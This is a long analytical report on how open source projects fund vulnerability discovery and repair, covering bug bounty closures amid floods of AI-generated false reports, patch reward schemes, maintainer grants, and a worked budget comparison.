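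The finder had to report the flaw to the project first, and could claim a reward only after the maintainers had fixed it and published an advisory naming the finder. If several people reported the same flaw, only the first got paid. Maintainers could also block a reward by complaining that the finder had behaved unprofessionally. These rules kept the IBB from paying for false reports, but the maintainers still had to read them.

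The finder received 80 percent of each reward and the project 20 percent. Of a $2,500 reward, the finder would get $2,000 and the project $500. If the project spent 60 hours on triage for each valid report, as in the example above, its share would come to $8.33 an hour, not counting time spent writing the fix. To pay for those hours at $100 each, the project would need $6,000, three times the finder's share.

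The IBB stopped accepting new submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne (2026) said that AI-assisted research had changed the balance between finding vulnerabilities and the capacity to fix them, and that the programme needed new incentives. It promised to process claims already submitted, and it still offers qualifying projects free use of its reporting platform, including AI-assisted triage. In May a HackerOne spokesperson said the programme was still paused, according to a Register article reposted by Blizine (2026). The programme seems not to have relaunched by mid-November.

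Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, lost its bounty as a direct result. It had paid rewards through the IBB since 2016 and has no budget of its own for them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says that the project still accepts reports through HackerOne and would consider paying again if it found a sponsor. Curl chose to stop paying because of bad reports, but Node.js stopped because its funding ended, so the two closures shouldn't both be counted as evidence that bounties attract too many bad reports.

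Google funded its own open source bounty, with rewards from $100 to $31,337, and had staff to assess the reports. It still stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through that programme on 1 October because most of the automated reports were invalid, according to Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*. Across its bounty programmes, however, Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million*.

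### Huntr and flaws in AI software

Huntr was the main bounty programme for open source AI software. Protect AI, the security company whose scanner Hugging Face uses, bought it in August 2023 and refocused it on AI. The first contest under Protect AI offered $50,000 for flaws in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, took over in July 2025.

Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* from before the 2026 closure required finders to show that a flaw was exploitable in practice. Huntr invited the project's maintainers to confirm or reject each report, and its own staff decided if nobody answered within 45 days. Huntr paid one bounty to the finder for a valid report and another to whoever fixed the flaw, normally a maintainer, so maintainers could earn money for fixing valid flaws but not for rejecting false reports.

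Huntr's scope left out many of the problems that have harmed AI developers most. Huntr normally rejected reports about secrets and private keys. It treated flaws in build pipelines as informational unless the maintainers asked for a review. It usually treated a local library's ability to load pickle files as informational too. A researcher who had noticed the weaknesses behind the two LiteLLM attacks would probably have earned nothing by reporting them to Huntr. The exclusions kept out many reports that are easy to write in bulk, but the bounty also covered vulnerabilities in code much better than tampering with releases as a result.

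Huntr has a separate programme for model files, which does cover malicious files that run code when someone loads them. One of its researchers, Mevlüt Akçam, found a flaw in Keras, a library for building neural networks (Palo Alto Networks, *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI*). The flaw, CVE-2025-1550, let a crafted model file run code through the model's configuration when loaded, even with the library's safe mode on. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* says that the company's paid model scanner draws on the work of more than 16,000 Huntr researchers. As Huntr's owner, the company therefore has a commercial reason to fund this research even if no maintainer or user pays for it.

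Huntr closed its programme for open source software to new reports on 30 June 2026. The *Huntr 2.0 FAQ* gives the burden of triage on maintainers as a major reason. Reports still unprocessed on 31 July stay private and earn nothing, so some real flaws may remain undisclosed unless the finder reported them elsewhere. The model file programme is still open. In Huntr's new competitions, participants attack AI agents in environments that Huntr controls, and its staff judge the results. The change frees maintainers from handling reports, but they also lose help finding flaws in their software and the bounties for fixing them.

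The Apache Software Foundation had already stopped accepting reports from Huntr, which offered bounties for flaws in some Apache projects. Finders sent reports through Huntr without following the foundation's own process. Apache Software Foundation's *huntr.com discontinued* says that the volume "exploded" while the quality "imploded", possibly because other bounties had closed. It also says Huntr didn't reply when told of the decision. An outside company can create work for a project by offering money for its flaws without paying for the triage. If the foundation is right about the cause, closing one bounty can also send its worst submitters to another.

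### How maintainers experience the reports

For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2025), Ayala, Ngo and Garcia asked 51 maintainers who had used Huntr to list its benefits and problems, 90 to rate how much each one mattered, and 17 to describe their experience in interviews. The maintainers most valued being told about flaws privately and the attention the programme brought to their projects. Their worst problems were finders who cared mainly about money or CVE numbers, and the pressure to review reports. Poor communication from finders bothered them least.

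These maintainers had all fixed at least one valid flaw reported through Huntr, so the study leaves out maintainers who received only false reports, who would probably be more negative. It also predates the surge of 2026. The complaint about CVE numbers is relevant to curl's experience because it suggests that some unwelcome reports would keep coming after bounty payments stopped.

Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* also complains that very few people who report a flaw ever help repair it. A bounty that pays the same either way gives them no reason to help.

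### Remedies for bad reports

Most of the proposed remedies change part of the submitter's calculation. The table shows their effect on the hypothetical $2,000 bounty, assuming that a working demonstration would add $60 to the cost of a guess and that careful researchers already make such demonstrations.

| Remedy | Break-even chance for a $2 guess | Break-even chance for a $200 investigation | Main cost to an honest newcomer |
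|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10% | None |
| $20 deposit, returned if the report is valid | 1.1% | 10.9% | Must risk $20 and be able to pay online |
| Working demonstration required | 3.1% | 10% | Must know how to exploit the flaw as well as find it |
| Reward cut to $200 | 1% | 100% | Can't recover the cost of careful work |
| No reward | Never pays | Never pays | Works for free |
| Minimum reputation | 0.1%, until failures lead to a block | 10%, for people with a record | Can't report until they have a record |

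A deposit looks best in the table because it makes guessing eleven times harder to justify and hardly affects careful researchers. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for curl because international payments, refunds and disputes would make more work for the maintainers, and because a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Twenty dollars is a much larger sum for a student in a poor country than for an American security company. A platform such as HackerOne could spare maintainers the extra work by handling payments for many projects at once, but the fee would still keep some people out.

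Requiring proof of exploitability filters out reports of flaws that don't exist. Google now asks for short, reproducible reports with a demonstration, and also gives credit for suggested fixes. But AI tools can write demonstrations too, and this may soon cost far less than the estimated $60. A demonstration can also work without showing a realistic danger. Stenberg describes AI-generated reports that combine curl's options in sequences hardly any real program would use. Maintainers then have to judge whether anyone would ever be at risk, which is often the hardest part of triage. Strictly requiring proof would also turn away people who find a real memory error but don't know how to exploit it.

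Reputation limits rely on the fact that a few people find most of the valid flaws. HackerOne lowers a submitter's score when a project rejects a report as invalid, but this wasn't enough to protect curl. Node.js went further and set a minimum HackerOne score for reporting a vulnerability. GitHub restructured the bounty for its own products in July 2026 and now has a public scheme and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

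A minimum score is hardest on newcomers, who can't send reports until they have had some accepted. Letting each new account send one or two trial reports would be fairer, though people could open several accounts. A limit on unfinished submissions would have a similar effect. curl already allows each contributor only two open proposals for code changes at a time. A limit of two reports would rarely affect an honest newcomer but would restrict someone sending machine-written reports in bulk.

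Ending payment is the simplest remedy, and it saves money. It mostly hurts skilled people who need the income, because hobbyists and companies with something to advertise can continue without it. curl's experience suggests that ending payment may reduce false reports but can't limit the total number of reports. A project that already has more valid reports than it can address has little reason to pay for more.

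A project can also ask a team it trusts to search for flaws. In August 2026 Stenberg asked AISLE, a security company, for a full review of curl. The company had sent 29 findings that month, and the maintainers accepted 28 as valid. AISLE reported 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's October release, according to its press release (AISLE, 2026). The company has an interest in publicising those figures, but Stenberg praised its accuracy in the same release. AISLE got the invitation because it had been sending curl good unsolicited reports since late 2025, which curl would not have seen if it had accepted reports only from people it already trusted.

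## Paying maintainers to repair and prevent vulnerabilities

Paying for repairs could help projects that already have more valid vulnerability reports than they can handle. Google began paying for security improvements to open source software in 2013. It reasoned that fixing a problem often takes more effort than finding it, according to ITPro's *Google launches open source bug bounty programme*. Companies, foundations and governments have since tried several other payment schemes, which differ mainly in what people have to do to get paid.

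| Programme | What triggers payment | Amount | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Patch Rewards | A security improvement that the project has accepted | $100 to $15,000 per patch, before any bonus | A panel at Google |
| Secure Open Source Rewards (closed) | A completed improvement to a critical project | $505 to $10,000 or more | The programme's organisers |
| GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund | Training, agreed improvements and two later check-ins | $10,000 per project | GitHub |
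| Tidelift | Continuing to meet a list of standards | A share of subscription income | Tidelift |
| Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund | An agreed plan of work | About €390,000 per project on average | The Sovereign Tech Agency |
| AI Cyber Challenge (finished) | A high score in a contest | $1.5 million to $4 million for the top three teams | DARPA, a US defence research agency |

### Rewards for accepted improvements

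Under Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules*, anyone can claim a reward for a patch, including a project's own core developers. The project must be on Google's list or use OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for testing programs with malformed data. Submitters can claim the reward once the maintainers have accepted the patch and a month has passed without anyone reversing it.

Google pays most for changes that prevent many flaws at once, such as replacing a component that reads untrusted files with one written in Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. The standard top reward is $15,000 for projects on the main list and $5,000 for those that qualify only through OSS-Fuzz. A useful one-line change earns $500 or $100, respectively. Until the end of 2025, Google doubled the reward for memory-safety improvements like the Rust replacement in projects on the main list. It tripled the reward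 in those it classed as core infrastructure for reading data, where the best patches could earn $45,000. Google decides case by case whether to pay for patches that repair a single vulnerability. Google's *Patch Rewards* lists past rewards of $10,000 for a protective barrier inside Struts, a web framework, and $5,000 for repairing a flaw that let attackers overload servers using the rs/cors library.

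These were the terms in 2025. Google suspended its open source bug bounty in October 2026, but that decision concerned vulnerability reports and may not affect patches. Since the end of 2024, Google has published the patches it rewards, so outsiders can at least judge whether they were worth the money.

In December 2019, Google also began offering projects $5,000 or $30,000 before they did any security work. According to SiliconANGLE (2019), maintainers often prioritize the features their sponsors want, and Google hoped that upfront money would let them work on security without depending on donations. Google asked for little in return beyond a short report on the results. It ended these payments in December 2024 and told applicants to use Patch Rewards instead, according to its *Open Source Security Subsidies Rules*. The change was probably hardest on volunteers who can't afford to work without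 knowing whether they'll be paid.

The Secure Open Source Rewards pilot had a wider scope. The Linux Foundation ran it from October 2021 with $1 million from Google. Qualifying work included securing build pipelines, signing releases and raising a project's Scorecard marks (Google, 2021). It also included pinning the tools in a build pipeline, which would have kept the altered Trivy out of LiteLLM's pipeline in March 2026, but the pilot had ended by then.

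The Linux Foundation's *Secure Open Source Rewards* describes a program that paid $353,000 for 189 improvements over 24 months, or about $1,870 each. The foundation called the results positive but concluded that the approach wouldn't scale. At the program's rate of about eight improvements a month, making one improvement to each of the 10,000 critical projects that Alpha-Omega wants to reach would take more than a century.

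The pilot doesn't seem to have run out of money. The Linux Foundation's *Secure Open Source (SOS)* lists a remaining balance of $571,060, although its spending figure doesn't match the $353,000. A more likely problem is that somebody qualified had to assess every claim. If an assessment took five hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $500, almost as much as the smallest reward.

### Three weeks of training and $10,000

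GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund pays maintainers to spend three weeks on their project's security. GitHub launched it in November 2024 with $1.25 million from Microsoft, American Express, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and others to fund 125 projects. Maintainers can apply if their project has an open source licence and they live in a region covered by GitHub's payment service. Each project agrees on goals with GitHub's security staff. In the 2026 session, projects received $6,000 during the three weeks and $2,000 at check-ins after six and twelve months, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*.

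The fund paid $1.38 million to 138 projects over its first three sessions. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026) reports that participants published 191 new CVE records and dealt with more than 600 leaked secrets. The payments come to about $7,200 per CVE record, not counting the cost of the trainers. Maintainers might have found some of these flaws without the fund, so the cost of each additional discovery may be higher. Dealing with leaked secrets may matter more than finding flaws, since LiteLLM's October attacker got in with a key that the company had published by mistake and never cancelled.

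GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* (2025) gives a larger number for the first two sessions, in which 71 projects "remediated over 1,100 vulnerabilities" detected by CodeQL, a scanner that looks for risky patterns in code. CodeQL can flag code that no attacker could exploit, so the count of CVE records is a stricter measure.

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, took part in the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund in September 2025. It began requiring a second proof of identity from maintainers, set up CodeQL to scan its code and wrote instructions for reporting flaws, according to *My Participation in GitHub Secure Open Source Fund* (rlucas7, 2026). The scans led the maintainers to repair a couple of vulnerabilities. Months later, they realised that the standard checks didn't suit SciPy very well, because it makes few network connections and needed closer checks of how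 its C and C++ code uses memory. GitHub's staff were still available to help with that.

GitHub values the payment at about $500 an hour, which implies 20 hours of work. But rlucas7 describes the sprint as full-time for most of September, and another SciPy maintainer couldn't attend because he had a full-time job. Three 40-hour weeks would make the rate about $83 an hour. GitHub concluded that the time limit mattered more than the money, and several participants said a longer programme would have been too much.

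The fund also does more for AI software than most of the others. Its participants include Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer; LangChain, a toolkit for building AI agents; and ONNX, a format for exchanging models. Ollama's developers examined how they distribute models and updates, and removed dependencies they didn't need. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote a plan for responding to attacks and audited their build jobs. Those steps protect OpenClaw's releases more than they protect users from malicious skills on ClawHub.

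### Monthly payments for meeting standards

Tidelift pays maintainers as long as they meet its standards. These include documenting a security policy, keeping track of dependencies and using two-factor authentication, according to Sonar's *Tidelift*. A package qualifies once enough of Tidelift's subscribers use it, and Tidelift says the package's monthly share then grows with each new subscriber.

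Monthly payments suit maintenance because the work is ongoing. But they depend on which packages paying companies use, so a library popular mainly with students or researchers may earn nothing. The amounts are also hard to predict. In 2018 Tidelift guaranteed at least $10,000 each to selected packages, according to App Developer Magazine. *Lifting Agreement* (kemitchell, 2018), a close reading of Tidelift's contract, found that the company could pay almost any amount it chose.

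Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, has since bought Tidelift. Tidelift promised maintainers that the sale wouldn't disrupt their arrangements, and Sonar was still recruiting maintainers at the end of 2025.

### Commissioned work in Germany

Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund commissions specific work on software that the public relies on. By 2024, after two years, it had invested over €23.5 million in more than 60 technologies, according to *The Sovereign Tech Fund* (Groh and Krakenbürger). The average of about €390,000 per technology would pay a developer for several years, whereas GitHub's $10,000 covers a few weeks. KDE, which makes desktop software for Linux, received more than €1 million in June 2026. *KDE Receives Over €1M from Sovereign Tech Fund for Software Development* (Nestor, 2026) gives the fund's total as €24.6 million, but this is probably out of date because it is so close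 to the 2024 figure.

A plan agreed in advance can include tedious work that no outsider would do for a reward, such as reorganising old code so that others can review it. But applicants have to wait for a decision, and how long they wait can depend on politics. The fund's yearly budget grew from €11.5 million in 2023 to €17 million in 2024, according to the European Commission. Then Germany's parliament failed to pass a 2025 budget before an election, and the Sovereign Tech Agency warned in *Applications Open* that decisions could take several months longer.

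The agency also has a separate programme to prevent and repair vulnerabilities. Supporters want the rest of Europe to copy the model. In May, OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026) asked the European Commission's president for an EU-wide fund.

### A competition for automatic repair

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, paid for tools that find and repair flaws without human help. Seven teams won $2 million each in the semifinal, according to DARPA (2024). The top three then won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million in the final. DARPA and its health counterpart added $1.4 million for teams that used their tools in critical infrastructure, bringing the total for these prizes to $23.9 million.

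The scoring favoured speed and penalised incorrect patches. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, thinks this penalty helped decide its place. Patch rewards have no such penalty, since someone who sends a bad patch simply doesn't get paid.

Besides the planted flaws, the teams found 18 real ones and patched 11, all in Java software. They didn't patch any of the real flaws they found in C, according to CyberScoop. *SoK* (2026), a research review of the contest, notes that the contest used only C and Java projects. Much AI software is in Python and C++, so the results may not carry over to it.

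DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) puts the average cost at about $152 per task and mentions that bug bounties can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison overstates the tools' cost advantage, because a successful task could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of somebody else's report or a combination of these. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total computing costs of $359,000, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws that the teams patched (43 planted and 11 real). A single team would have spent less per flaw, since several teams often worked on the same one.

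None of these figures includes the prizes, which paid for research as well as repairs. All seven teams agreed to release their tools as open source, and the winners are working with OpenSSF to make theirs practical for everyday use, according to Georgia Tech's *From Competition to Community*. The prize money went to the teams, though, and the maintainers still had to review the patches.

### Schemes since the Internet Bug Bounty paused

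Since March 2026, new schemes have mostly offered maintainers help instead of cash. OpenAI's Patch the Planet, launched in June, provides engineers as well as patches. In its first week, it identified 51 issues across 19 projects and fixed 19 of the issues, according to *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026). The first week's results are little evidence of whether the engineers will stay, but fixing more than a third of the issues so quickly compares well with Project Glasswing's backlog.

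In spring 2026, Google began requiring people who reported flaws through its open source bounty to reproduce them in OSS-Fuzz or show that the project had already accepted a patch, according to Clubic's *L'IA menace le gagne-pain des chasseurs de failles*. The stricter rule didn't save the bounty. HackerOne says it wants to redesign the Internet Bug Bounty, which gave only 20 percent of each reward to the project, so that discoveries lead to "durable remediation outcomes".

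Until June, Huntr paid people who fixed flaws in AI software as well as people who found them. No cash reward specifically for these repairs seems to have replaced it. Maintainers of an AI project can still apply to GitHub's fund, but they must wait for a new session and can't claim payment for a repair they have just made.

ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, ended its paid contributor programme in November, according to *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026). Gooding groups the decision with the stricter contribution rules that projects have adopted as AI-generated code strains their maintainers. When anyone can produce a change in minutes, there is a stronger case for paying people to review changes rather than write them.

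### What the payments encourage

Paying per patch can encourage people to delay repairs. Suppose a maintainer notices a flaw she could fix this afternoon, but a reward scheme will open to her project next month. If she waits, she might earn $500, but her users remain exposed until then. A dishonest developer could also write insecure code and later get paid to fix it. Google's rules don't exclude patches to the submitter's own earlier code.

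Developers probably rarely plant flaws to be paid for fixing them. The panel can refuse any claim, a project's history shows who wrote each line, and a developer caught doing it would lose a reputation worth much more than the reward. Google also prefers changes that remove a whole class of errors, which are hard to set up in advance. A funder could reduce the risk further by refusing to pay people to repair code they wrote in the past year, although this would also exclude some honest maintainers.

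Google's reward amounts make it unprofitable to split an improvement into several smaller patches. In a project on the main list, a moderately complex patch earns $7,500, while five one-line changes together earn $2,500. Google also accepts no more than three patches a month from each person.

That limit protects Google's panel but not the maintainers. Someone with an AI tool could send 100 patches to various projects and claim rewards for the three that the maintainers accepted. If each rejected patch took an hour to read, the maintainers would have done 97 hours of unpaid work that Google never saw. The panel can share a reward with maintainers who put a lot of effort into a patch, but a rejected patch earns no reward to share.

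Flat payments avoid that flood but make it hard to verify effort. In the third session of GitHub's fund, 99 percent of projects finished with GitHub's core security features enabled. GitHub can easily check whether the features are on, but that doesn't show that anybody reads the warnings. Tidelift's standards have the same weakness, because a project can publish an excellent security policy and still take months to answer a report. GitHub holds back 40 percent of the money until the later check-ins, which gives maintainers a reason to continue the work for a year.

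After that year the payments stop, but the scanners keep producing warnings. $10,000 spread over twelve months is about $192 a week, which pays for less than two hours of work at $100 an hour. One-off money therefore works best for changes that need little upkeep, such as replacing a stored token with Trusted Publishing, and poorly for triage, which somebody has to do every week.

### Whether money increases the work

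People who enjoy doing something for free sometimes lose interest once someone pays them for it, an effect economists call crowding out. If this happened to maintainers, a small grant could do more harm than good.

*Understanding the Motivations, Participation, and Performance of Open Source Software Developers* (Roberts, Hann and Slaughter, 2006) followed contributors to Apache projects. Payment didn't seem to reduce their enjoyment of the work. Paid contributors did more than average, but companies may have hired the people who were already most productive.

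The results for donations are less encouraging. GitHub Sponsors, which lets people and companies pay developers directly, had passed on over $60 million by late 2024. *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) studied about 100,000 GitHub users. Developers who signed up produced more afterwards, even though signing up didn't guarantee any money. But once they received a sponsorship, whatever the amount, they started fewer new projects and did less other work for the community, though they didn't write less code. *Who, What, Why and How?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that sponsorship increased activity only slightly and briefly.

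A decline in community work is more worrying for security than a decline in new projects, because projects already have too few people to review reports and patches. Starting fewer projects might not matter for security, and could even help if developers maintained their existing ones instead.

People can also offer an issue bounty, which is money for solving a particular problem. *Studying the Association between Bountysource Bounties and the Issue-Addressing Likelihood of GitHub Issue Reports* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examined 3,509 GitHub issues with bounties worth about $406,000 in total. Developers were more likely to solve an issue if someone had offered the bounty early. Old issues often stayed unsolved even after someone offered a bounty, perhaps because they were the hardest. Hiring someone is therefore probably a better way to fix a project's oldest vulnerabilities than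 offering a bounty.

The evidence for paying maintainers regularly is favourable but weaker than it sounds. Socket quotes Tidelift's chief executive as saying that paid maintainers are 55 percent more likely to implement important security and maintenance practices. The figure comes from Tidelift's own survey and is open to the same doubts as its other results. Public funding may have let existing maintainers work more in the four projects that gained activity but hardly any contributors, which would be useful while the funding lasted.

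Companies already support open source, mostly by paying people to work on it. A 2024 study by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard researchers estimated that organisations invest $7.7 billion a year, 86 percent of it as work by their own employees and contractors. Only 6 percent of those surveyed called comprehensive security audits a priority, so most of this work probably goes into what the companies need for their own products.

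### Dividing $100,000

Suppose a funder has $100,000 to spend on one library in a year. It can pay $2,000 for each valid vulnerability report, $500 for each accepted patch, or $100 an hour to a part-time maintainer for 1,000 hours. It could also split the money, spending $10,000 on bounties, $20,000 on patch rewards and $70,000 on the maintainer.

As in the earlier example of AI-drafted patches, an ordinary repair takes the project ten hours, four of them for writing the patch, or seven if an outsider supplies a good patch that takes an hour to read. Each valid report paid for by the bounty arrives with four false ones, which take three hours each to dismiss. How many flaws the project repairs then depends on its circumstances:

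- **Overworked volunteers:** There are 150 known flaws, and the volunteers have 400 hours for security.
- **Difficult repairs:** There are 250 known flaws, and the volunteers have 1,400 hours. Writing a patch takes 20 hours instead of four, but companies have already written many patches for their private copies and will share them for $500 each.
- **Hidden flaws:** There are only ten known flaws, and the volunteers have 1,400 hours but don't search for more. A paid maintainer finds one flaw for every 40 hours of searching, and the volunteers repair it.

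| Use of the $100,000 | Overworked volunteers | Difficult repairs | Hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money spent | 40 | 53 | 10 |
| All on bounties | 0 | At most 30 | **60** |
| All on patch rewards | 57 | **200** | 10 |
| All on a part-time maintainer | **140** | 92 | 35 |
| Split three ways | 116 | 107 | 32 |

The bounty works worst when the volunteers are overworked. Fifty valid reports would arrive with 200 false ones, and the volunteers would need 600 hours to dismiss the false ones but have only 400. The bounty works best when the project has time to spare and nobody is looking for flaws.

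Patch rewards are the better option only if other people have already done the difficult work of writing the patches and the volunteers have time to review them. Overworked volunteers could handle 57 good patches, so $71,500 of the reward money would go unspent. If nine unusable patches arrived with every good one and the volunteers read them all, they would complete 25 repairs, compared with 40 without any rewards.

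Funding a part-time maintainer never turns out very badly, because the paid hours can go to whatever the project lacks. That depends on finding someone who knows the code and paying them again the following year. The split is never the best option, but it is second best in two cases and protects a funder who doesn't know which case applies. A funder who can ask the maintainers how many valid reports are waiting and how many hours they have can do better than the split. For a project like curl in late 2026, with about ten reports arriving a day, the answers would clearly favour paying for hours.
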